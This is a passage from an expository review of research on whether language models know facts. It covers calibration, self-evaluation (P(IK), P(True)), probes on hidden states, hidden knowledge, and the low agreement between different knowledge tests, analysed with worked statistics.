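| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
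|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model ranked the questions very well, but its probabilities were inaccurate. On the missing-word task, it gave nearly every question a low score and also ranked the questions poorly. Neither model learned P(IK) from GSM8K, so the last row shows how much a more varied training set helps on an unfamiliar task.

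P(IK) also depends on information in the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. A researcher testing what the model has stored must therefore keep such material out of the prompt.

### How well current models state their confidence

Today's chat and reasoning models differ from the base models of 2022, and most users can only ask them for a stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on short factual questions. They tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. They sampled ten answers to each question, with a confidence score from 1 to 100. For comparison, they trained a probe on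 the model's hidden state just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be correct.

| Questions | Qwen3-14B's accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| Natural Questions | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The stated confidence scores were far too high, and the error grew as the questions got harder. Some were still informative. Qwen's had an AUROC of 0.81 on EntityQuestions despite their large calibration error, but Ministral's had an AUROC of only 0.53 on SimpleQA Verified, barely better than chance.

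The probe was much better calibrated on all four datasets, although its training questions came only from TriviaQA. It was weak at picking the correct answer from several answers to the same question, with an AUROC of about 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions the model knows the answer to. This makes it suitable for testing knowledge, though less useful for choosing an answer.

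Larger models also tend to be overconfident, but the size of the error depends on the questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models reported an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were too confident on difficult logic questions and not confident enough on science trivia, which was easy for most of them. People show the same pattern. It arises whenever confidence is only loosely related to difficulty, because accuracy then changes more with difficulty than confidence does.

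Results for newer models come mostly from tasks other than factual recall. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents that answer questions from evidence. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had a model estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical problems and then try to resolve them.

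| Model | Task | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | naming an author | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | naming an author | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | naming an author | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | naming an author | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | answering from evidence | about 98% | about 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | resolving open problems | 61.7% | 10.3% |

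Some recent models can state reasonable confidence on a hard task, but others still overstate it badly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread among 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103, where lower is better. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, which a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so better answers explain part of the spread. These results don't show that the best models are calibrated on ordinary short factual questions.

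A high confidence rating may also reflect a model's willingness to give an answer more than the answer's chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating scale, confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

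That gap alone is weak evidence, because if a model withholds every answer below some confidence level, its confidence will predict the decision very well even if it is only an estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore took the four models that did not reason first and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In these models, stated confidence seems to combine an estimate of correctness with a willingness to stand by the answer. This is less clear for reasoning models, because their token probabilities at the answer often predicted correctness less well than their stated confidence did.

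### What post-training does

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program marks as correct. Several studies have found that it harms calibration. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in an early assistant, though raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it on three sets of questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models from several families were calibrated over the meanings of their answers when answering without reasoning first, but post-trained versions could be overconfident.

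One explanation is how answers are rewarded. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. The same paper cites evidence that assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. Researchers measuring P(True) should therefore present every answer the same way.

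*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides contrary evidence from tests of 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Post-trained versions of Qwen3 had better calibration and discrimination than the base versions, and turning on reasoning improved both further. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. A base model isn't trained to follow a request for a confidence score, so post-training could easily improve its stated confidence while distorting its answer probabilities. Tao and colleagues also found an improvement in token probabilities, but they averaged these over the whole response, including a short explanation, rather than measuring the probability of the answer itself.

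Tao and colleagues also found that confidence was less reliable in knowledge-heavy subjects, such as law and history, than in mathematics or biology. The best of their three measures used a second model to score the hedging in a response, such as "probably" or "might", and it outperformed the confidence number stated by the tested model.

Further training can repair some of the damage. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence scores in a model's own answers with the probe's scores and fine-tuned the base model on the result. On the three datasets not used in training, the average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training raised the correlation between a model's stated confidence and the accuracy of its sampled answers from 0.18 to 0.52. These methods are useful for building a better assistant, but they produce a new version of the model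 and don't make the existing version's reports more reliable. Researchers also can't usually apply them to a commercial model.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

A model could predict its own accuracy fairly well by judging how hard a question looks. Questions about obscure people are hard for most models, so a low P(IK) might not reflect anything specific to the model that produced it. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example, since people know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. A model demonstrates privileged access to its knowledge only if it predicts its own accuracy better than an outsider who sees the same question.

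Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design that were trained on different text. They looked only at trivia questions that just one of the models answered correctly.

| | 650 questions only model 1 got right | 826 questions only model 2 got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1's average P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model 2's average P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's accuracy. Model 2 was better than model 1 at predicting model 2's accuracy (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two were equally good at predicting model 1's (0.863 each).

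Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a similar comparison with probes. They trained one probe on a model's own hidden states and others on the states of different models reading the same question, all to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. Over all questions, the model's own states had no reliable advantage. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so one model's states could substitute for another's. On the questions where only one was right, the probe on the model's own states was better in all nine factual comparisons. It closed about 5% of the gap between the best probe on another model's states and a perfect score. It had no such advantage in mathematics.

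Both experiments suggest that models have some private information about which facts they can recall, but not much. The main comparisons used models with at most 12 billion parameters, so larger ones could differ. Also, a probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden states, and a model may not use it when asked how confident it is.

Studies of other kinds of self-knowledge have had mixed results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) found no privileged access in 21 open models asked about grammar and word prediction. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' reports about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own report did. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, a model's own explanations of its behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations by other models. Behaviour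 and grammar are different from factual recall, so these results don't settle whether a model can report which facts it knows.

### Confidence in a popular error

One objection to self-report is that a model that has learned a popular error will also be confident in it. If everything model B learned about the Sun's colour points to yellow, asking it to check that answer only draws on the same mistaken information. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that base models learn to imitate human writing and that their analysis doesn't separate "the truth" from "what humans say".

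Evidence from models' internal states supports the objection. Ashuach and colleagues cite Chi and others (2025), who found that these states are indistinguishable when a model recalls something false and when it recalls something true. If that holds generally, even a probe would classify a well-learned error as true. In an example from Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and stated a confidence of 85%. The correct answer was Glasgow, yet the probe still gave York 66%. Overconfidence on hard questions may worsen the problem, because a question about the colour of the Sun looks easy.

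The main evidence against the objection is that Kadavath and colleagues' large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA's questions about popular errors. A model calibrated on such questions can't be wrong about most of the answers in which it is highly confident. But the test was multiple-choice, so the true answer appeared next to the popular one and could have prompted a correction that the models would not have produced otherwise. Calibration is also an average. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors.

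Because its training labels come from an answer key, P(IK) could also learn that a model often fails on questions about everyday beliefs, and so give the Sun question a low score even for model B. This is unlikely if P(IK) is trained only on ordinary trivia, since it generalised poorly to some new tasks. Training it on popular errors might help, but it could then succeed by recognising trick questions, without any information about the Sun.

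The objection is strongest when the model has never learned the expert answer. A model that was also trained on text saying the Sun is white may keep answering "yellow" but give that answer a low P(True), which would be a sign of an elicitation failure. A high P(True) for "yellow" doesn't show that the model hasn't learned the expert answer, because it may have learned it but not use it when evaluating "yellow".

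## Can a model know an answer that it does not give?

Counting correct answers, comparing answers to reworded questions and measuring semantic entropy all depend on what a model writes, so they can't detect a fact that never appears in its answers. If the model knows the fact, the result is a false rejection. Researchers have looked for such facts by using a model's internal states to score candidate answers, showing the model the text it probably learned the fact from, and changing the prompt.

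### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al.) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the degree to which it scores correct answers above plausible wrong ones. The score can come from any method that uses information from the model, so the definition is always relative to a particular scoring method, S.

For a question q, the researcher collects the correct answers a, including alternative names, and a set of plausible wrong answers w. Then

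K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (number of pairs).

If a question has several wordings, the researcher averages K over them. A K of 1 means full knowledge, and random scores would give about 0.5. K resembles the AUROC, but it only compares answers to the same question.

An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores: the likelihood of the answer, that likelihood adjusted for length, and P(True). For the internal score, they used a linear probe. It took the model's hidden state after the question and a candidate answer, and estimated the probability that the candidate was correct.

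The table shows a real case from Gemma 2 9B, which was asked "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The question is harder than it looks because B58 is the name of both a Volvo bus and a BMW engine.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Likelihood | Length-adjusted likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
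| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. By likelihood, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so K is 3/8. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count toward K. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

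The probe still gave both correct answers a probability below 50%, so using it to accept or reject single answers with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected both. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have full knowledge by this definition even if no answer looks likely to be correct.

### The size of the gap

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions of four types. The probe gave a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to raising K from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

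P(True) was the best external score in every combination. A model can therefore often recognise that an answer is correct even when it is unlikely to produce it, and researchers can detect this without access to its hidden states. If the model's token probabilities are available, researchers can check for false rejections with little computation by applying P(True) to the answer key.

For more than half of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list. For about one in eight of these questions (7.2% of all questions), the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model gave it a likelihood below 1%. For the rest, either the model lacked the fact or the probe could not detect it.

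Such facts are hard to recover in practice. Greedy answers were correct on 21.2% of the questions, and choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but a researcher can't add that answer without already knowing it.

One grading mistake can lower a K of 1, so the share of fully known facts is more sensitive to grading mistakes than the average K is. The study included no model above 9 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much hidden knowledge today's largest models have.

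### Encoding a fact and recalling it

Calderon and colleagues looked for unexpressed facts without using internal states, which let them include commercial models. They say a model has encoded a fact if it can produce the fact from the original Wikipedia passage, and knows the fact if it can recall it without the passage. They repeated the questions with reasoning allowed, which gives five profiles.

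| Profile | Encoded? | Known without reasoning? | Known with reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

The 13 models ranged from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro. The strongest encoded nearly all the facts but failed to recall 11–12% of them even with reasoning. Within the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest, but many of the errors became recall failures. Increasing a model's size apparently improves its storage of facts more than its retrieval of them.

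Recall was much worse for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% in the first group and 63.3% in the second. A test based only on answers would therefore wrongly count far more obscure facts than familiar ones as unknown.

Reversed questions were also harder, but not when the models could choose from a list. In the multiple-choice version, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The models could apparently recognise reversed links that they had trouble recalling.

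Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for obscure facts and 11.3 for familiar ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2. Models built for reasoning also gave correct answers more consistently when they reasoned. This is evidence against the explanation that reasoning only makes answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often.

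The method's weak point is that the passage, typically about 100 words long, may contain clues to the answer. Calderon and colleagues told the model that selected the facts to avoid guessable ones. The smallest Gemma failed on 85% of facts even when given the passage, so the passages don't simply give most answers away, but a stronger model could infer more from the same text. Testing a model on passages about events after its training would show how often it guesses correctly. The researchers chose Wikipedia because developers probably train on it, but they did not check whether the models had seen the passages. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises research on both outputs and internal states for rarely checking what a model saw in training.

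### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, sorted wrong answers by whether the same model could answer correctly under another prompt. They used three steps:

1. They asked each question after three solved examples and collected one greedy answer and five sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5.
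2. If none of the six answers contained the correct one, they labelled the case an error from ignorance. If all six did, they treated the fact as known. They left out everything in between.
3. They asked about the known facts again under a different prompt and labelled any wrong answer an error despite knowledge.

The new prompts ranged from harmless to misleading. The mildest asked for factual and precise answers. Others were written in the voice of an invented person, or described a weak student named Bob who only needed to pass a test. The most extreme put three wrongly answered questions before the real one. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B got known facts wrong.

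| New prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Request for factual answers | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Invented person | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Bob's test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Wrong examples | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Even the mildest prompt caused errors. Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when given the plain prompt, but the Arctic fox when asked to be factual. The models also made these errors on largely different questions, so a list of questions that one model gets wrong despite knowing the answers would be of little use for another.

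To test the labels, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9–51% of errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and prompt, but only 0.8–3.2% of errors from ignorance. *HACK* used steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it answers. Steering reduced errors made despite knowledge by up to 22% and errors from ignorance by less than 8%.

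These results partly follow from how the facts were selected. The facts in the "despite knowledge" group are those the model had just answered correctly six times out of six, so almost any change that weakens the effect of the new prompt should help. The results do show that the labels predict which errors are easy to correct, but not that the model lacks the facts in the other group.

Neither a run of wrong answers nor SliCK's Unknown grade establishes that a model doesn't know a fact. Gemma would almost certainly get the label "ignorance" for the Volvo question, even though the probe ranked the correct answers first.

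### What the probe may have learned instead

A probe, unlike the model's output, is trained on the researcher's labelled examples. It could succeed because it learned the facts from the labels, or because it learned to detect some other feature that usually goes with a correct answer.

The first possibility, that the probe copied the answers to the test questions from its training data, is the easiest to rule out. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that did not appear in the test. For marriages, they also removed training questions about anyone who was a correct answer in the test, because learning whom Ann married would also reveal whom her husband married.

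A probe might also detect that a question is easy. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly with classifiers that use only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject area. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state added 2.4 percentage points of accuracy over the best such classifier, but did 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. Differences this small could be noise. But for Llama 3.2 3B, the hidden state added 21–25 points on samples from two standard question sets. The comparison by Ashuach and colleagues with probes on other models' states also suggests that probes may be detecting easy questions, since the model's own states had only a small advantage, and only on factual questions. That advantage grew in the later layers, as expected if it came from retrieving a fact.

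Both controls are a serious problem for the claim that a probe shows what a model knows by predicting which questions the model will get right. They matter less for *Inside-Out*, where all the candidates answer the same question. A probe that used only the question would give them equal scores, and K would be 0. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing its correct greedy answer with a wrong answer to the same question. The probe therefore couldn't learn its task by detecting whether the model knew the answer.

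The form of the answer is harder to rule out. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models to write logical conclusions and then predicted which ones were correct. Ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the hidden states. These features were unusually informative because the models often failed by writing fragments, so the result may not hold for answers that are short names.

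*Inside-Out* could still have a problem of this kind. The correct answers in the probe's training set matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the researchers sampled the wrong ones at a temperature of 2, which makes odd answers more likely. The correct answers that they added by hand also came from the dataset, so the probe may have partly learned what a typical dataset entry looks like. A classifier that sees only the text of the candidates would be a useful control. Likelihood can't explain the result, because a probe that had only learned to prefer likely answers would have ranked the answers the model never generated near the bottom.

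A probe could also detect that a model is recalling something, whether or not it is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted wrong answers by how strongly they depended on the subject of the question, which they measured by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and seeing how much its predictions changed. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago probably relies on a strong learned link between the two, while one that names Portland as the birthplace of an unknown person does not. For LLaMA-3, detection methods were good at telling correct answers from errors without a strong link (AUROC 0.86–0.93), but much worse at telling them from errors with one (0.48–0.69, where 0.5 is chance).

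None of the controls in *Inside-Out* fully answers this objection. In the Volvo case, the probe ranked "BMW" low even though the model strongly favoured it, so the probe doesn't always follow the strongest association. But the average K doesn't show how often the probe would rank a well-learned error low.

### Hidden knowledge or a misplaced cut-off?

Villuri and colleagues also question whether the knowledge that probes find is hidden. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so it got 50% right. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO", which requires no training, did nearly as well, at 0.887.

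Most of the information had therefore reached the output. The score for "YES" was higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it always exceeded the score for "NO". Moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81.0%, and putting four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage in AUROC shrank to 0.008.

A model's "yes" or "no" to a proposed answer is thus poor evidence of what it knows if it says "yes" to nearly everything. Comparing P(True) across several candidates avoids this problem, because adding the same amount to every candidate's output score doesn't change how the candidates rank. A misplaced cut-off also can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores and P(True) was among the external scores.

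The gap could still be smaller than 40%. By definition, hidden knowledge exceeds what any external score reveals, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. They also trained their probe on 2,000 labelled examples but gave P(True) no training. A better prompt, or some training for the external score, might close part of the gap, while a better probe could widen it. The results from Villuri and colleagues can't show how large the gap is, because they concern logic puzzles, where the premises are in the prompt and the model doesn't need to recall a fact.

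### Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it

The researcher has to supply the correct answer to calculate K, so a high K shows that the model can recognize the answer. Recognition is a weaker ability than recall, as the multiple-choice results of Calderon and colleagues suggest. Similarly, a person may be able to pick a name from a list but not remember it unaided.

Picking out the correct answer is more convincing evidence of knowledge when there are many difficult alternatives. Gekhman and colleagues took the wrong candidates from the model's own samples, so most were answers it treated as plausible. A random ranking puts the correct answer first one time in four if there are three wrong candidates, but less than one time in 50 if there are 50. Long lists rule out luck as a general explanation, but they don't rule out familiarity. The name of a person's spouse may rank first because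 the two names often appear together, even if the model doesn't connect them with marriage. A researcher could test for this by adding the person's siblings and colleagues to the candidates.

The question of the Sun's colour has only a few candidate answers. Suppose model B gives "yellow" a likelihood of 0.97, "white" 0.02, "orange" 0.006 and "red" 0.004. "White" is more likely than two of the three wrong answers, so K is 2/3, although the model almost always says "yellow". For a lay–expert question, the important comparison is between the expert answer and the lay answer. K can be high even when the model gets that comparison wrong, because it also counts comparisons with other candidates that are easier to reject. If a probe ranked "white" first, that would be some evidence of an elicitation failure. But a random ranking of the four colours would put "white" first a quarter of the time,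 so this one question can't show that model B holds the fact.

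## How far do the tests agree on the same questions?

If several tests all measure whether a model knows a fact, they should usually give the same result on the same question. *Do We Know What LLMs Don’t Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, and reports agreement as low as 7% between two tests. Those two tests could have agreed on at most 7.4% of the questions, so the 7% figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is. But even after allowing for such limits, the tests in the study agree very little.

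### Six tests on the same questions

Zhao and colleagues compared six tests. Each test accepts a question if it counts the model as knowing the answer, and rejects it otherwise.

| Test | The test rejects a question if … |
|---|---|
| TokProb | the model's probability for its answer is below a cut-off |
| AskCal | the model's stated confidence is below a cut-off |
| Embedding | a classifier trained on the model's hidden states predicts that it doesn't know |
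| SelfRef | the model calls its own answer false (a yes-or-no version of P(True)) |
| MoreInfo | the model says it needs more information |
| NOTA | the model picks an added option, "none of the above" |

The questions came from two multiple-choice sets. MMLU contains exam questions on academic subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, which depends more on common sense than on recalling facts. From each set, the researchers used 1,000 questions to choose cut-offs and train the classifier, and another 1,000 to run the tests. The models were Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and four Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

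The study did not include SliCK or semantic entropy. It also had no open questions, and the models did not reason before answering.

Each comparison involved either one test with two versions of a prompt, or two tests with the same prompt. If A₁ and A₂ are the sets of accepted questions, and R₁ and R₂ the sets of rejected ones, the main measures are

IoU_acc = |A₁ ∩ A₂| / |A₁ ∪ A₂|,

IoU_rej = |R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|,

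IoU_cons = 2 × IoU_acc × IoU_rej / (IoU_acc + IoU_rej),

DecCons = |(A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (R₁ ∩ R₂)| / |A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ R₁ ∪ R₂|.

IoU_cons, the overlap score (IoU stands for "intersection over union"), is the harmonic mean of the first two measures, so it is low if either is low. DecCons, or decision consistency, is the share of questions that get the same verdict both times.

The rate of agreement and the overlap score can differ a lot. Suppose two tests each reject 100 of 1,000 questions and share 20 of those rejections. They give the same verdict on 84% of the questions, but their overlap score is only 0.20.

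### Changing the prompt but not the question

Zhao and colleagues changed the prompts in four ways that should not affect what a model knows. They inserted spaces, added a typo, shuffled the answer options, or put one trivial solved example (such as 2 + 2) before the question.

Extra spaces reduced overlap the least, and shuffling the options reduced it more than typos did. For Mistral on MMLU, TokProb's overlap score was 0.74 with extra spaces and 0.40 with shuffled options, while SelfRef's scores were 0.67 and 0.46. AskCal did far worse on HellaSwag, scoring 0.05 after shuffling.

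The solved example had the most erratic effect. MoreInfo's overlap score for Mistral on MMLU fell to 0.04, probably because the model copied the example, in which the answer to "Do you need more information?" was "No". The test rejected 14% of the questions without the example and less than 1% on average with it. TokProb's score was 0.97, but Mistral gave the same answer to only 68% of the questions that TokProb accepted both times, so a test can return the same verdict even when the answer has changed.

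The tests did not become steadily more consistent as model size increased. Averaged over the four changes on MMLU, TokProb's overlap score was 0.59, 0.51, 0.64 and 0.75 for the Llama models in order of size. AskCal's was 0.25, 0.69, 0.42 and 0.53, and NOTA's was no higher for the largest model than for the smallest.

Zhao and colleagues blame the tests rather than the models for this inconsistency. That seems only partly fair, because shuffling can change which option a model picks, and a test that scores the model's answer should be sensitive to that change.

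Abstain F1, the usual measure of a test's quality, would not show most of these changes in verdicts. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected questions that the model gets wrong) and recall (the share of wrongly answered questions that the test rejects). SelfRef's Abstain F1 for Mistral on MMLU was 0.50 with the original prompts and 0.50 on average after the changes to spacing, spelling and option order, even though many individual verdicts changed. Those changes matter if a researcher wants to select particular questions.

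### How often two tests gave the same verdict

The 7% figure is for Mistral on HellaSwag and applies to AskCal and NOTA, among other pairs of tests. On MMLU, AskCal and NOTA agreed on 54% of the questions.

Zhao and colleagues call NOTA and MoreInfo the most similar pair. They report agreement between 0.62 and 0.89 in all set-ups and suggest that the two rely on related signals. But their charts also show agreement of 0.31 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.94 for the 70-billion-parameter one, both outside that range.

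Agreement between the tests did not rise steadily with model size either. SelfRef agreed with each of the other five tests on about half of the questions, whether the model had 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. The other five agreed with each other more often on the largest model, where every pair agreed on at least 79% of the questions. However, two tests that accept nearly every answer will agree on nearly every question, and a better model gives the tests more answers to accept.

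### Acceptance rates limit agreement

Suppose one test accepts a share a of the questions, another accepts a share b, and both accept a share x. They both reject 1 − a − b + x, so their total agreement is

agreement = 1 − a − b + 2x.

The shared part x can't be larger than the smaller of a and b, and it can't be smaller than a + b − 1 or zero. Therefore

|a + b − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

If one test accepts 95% of the questions and the other accepts 10%, they must agree on between 5% and 15% of the questions. They reach 15% if the more lenient test accepts every question that the stricter one accepts. In that case, the two tests could rank all the questions in the same order and differ only in their thresholds for acceptance.

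We also need to know how much agreement would arise by chance. If the verdicts of the two tests are unrelated, the expected agreement is

chance = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

For the tests that accept 95% and 10% of the questions, chance agreement is 14%. The formula also explains SelfRef's odd result. A test that accepts exactly half of the questions has a chance agreement of 50% with any other test. SelfRef accepted between 51% and 56% of the questions in three of the four combinations of model and question set with available acceptance rates, so unrelated verdicts would agree about half the time.

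Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

In their appendix, Zhao and colleagues give acceptance rates for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which can be used to calculate the limits and kappa for each pair. The table shows a selection.

| Model, questions | Pair (share accepted by each) | Possible agreement | Chance | Reported | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HellaSwag | AskCal (0.6%), NOTA (93.2%) | 6.2–7.4% | 7.3% | 7% | about 0 |
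| Mistral, HellaSwag | AskCal (0.6%), Embedding (1.3%) | 98.1–99.3% | 98.1% | 98% | about 0 |
| Mistral, HellaSwag | NOTA (93.2%), MoreInfo (93.6%) | 86.8–99.6% | 87.7% | 88% | about 0 |
| Mistral, HellaSwag | TokProb (45.9%), SelfRef (55.8%) | 1.7–90.1% | 49.5% | 49% | −0.01 |
| Llama 8B, HellaSwag | TokProb (90.5%), AskCal (19.7%) | 10.2–29.2% | 25.5% | 26% | 0.01 |
| Llama 8B, HellaSwag | AskCal (19.7%), Embedding (26.5%) | 53.8–93.2% | 64.2% | 68% | 0.11 |
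| Llama 8B, MMLU | NOTA (92.7%), MoreInfo (93.0%) | 85.7–99.7% | 86.7% | 88% | 0.10 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | TokProb (90.4%), Embedding (76.6%) | 67.0–86.2% | 71.5% | 78% | 0.23 |

The 7% agreement between AskCal and NOTA is almost completely determined by how many questions each test accepted. AskCal accepted six of the 1,000 questions and NOTA accepted 932, so their agreement would have rounded to 6% or 7% regardless of which questions each accepted. The figure is therefore not evidence for or against the two tests measuring the same thing.

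High agreement can be just as uninformative. AskCal and Embedding agreed on 98% of the questions because both rejected nearly all of them. Their reported overlap score of 0.00 means that none of the six questions AskCal accepted was among the 13 that Embedding accepted. NOTA rejected 68 questions and MoreInfo rejected 64, and their overlap score implies that they had only about five of these in common, compared with four expected by chance. This undermines the suggestion that NOTA and MoreInfo rely on related signals, at least for Mistral on HellaSwag.

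The published data also contain errors, since five of the 60 agreement figures for these two models fall outside the possible limits. Three of the five are for Mistral on MMLU, so the table leaves that combination out. For example, NOTA and MoreInfo accepted 93.8% and 86.0% of those questions, so they must have agreed on at least 79.8%, but the reported figure is 74%. The agreement figures and the acceptance rates may come from different runs. The other two errors affect one pair of tests in each Llama combination, so the remaining Llama values need some caution too.

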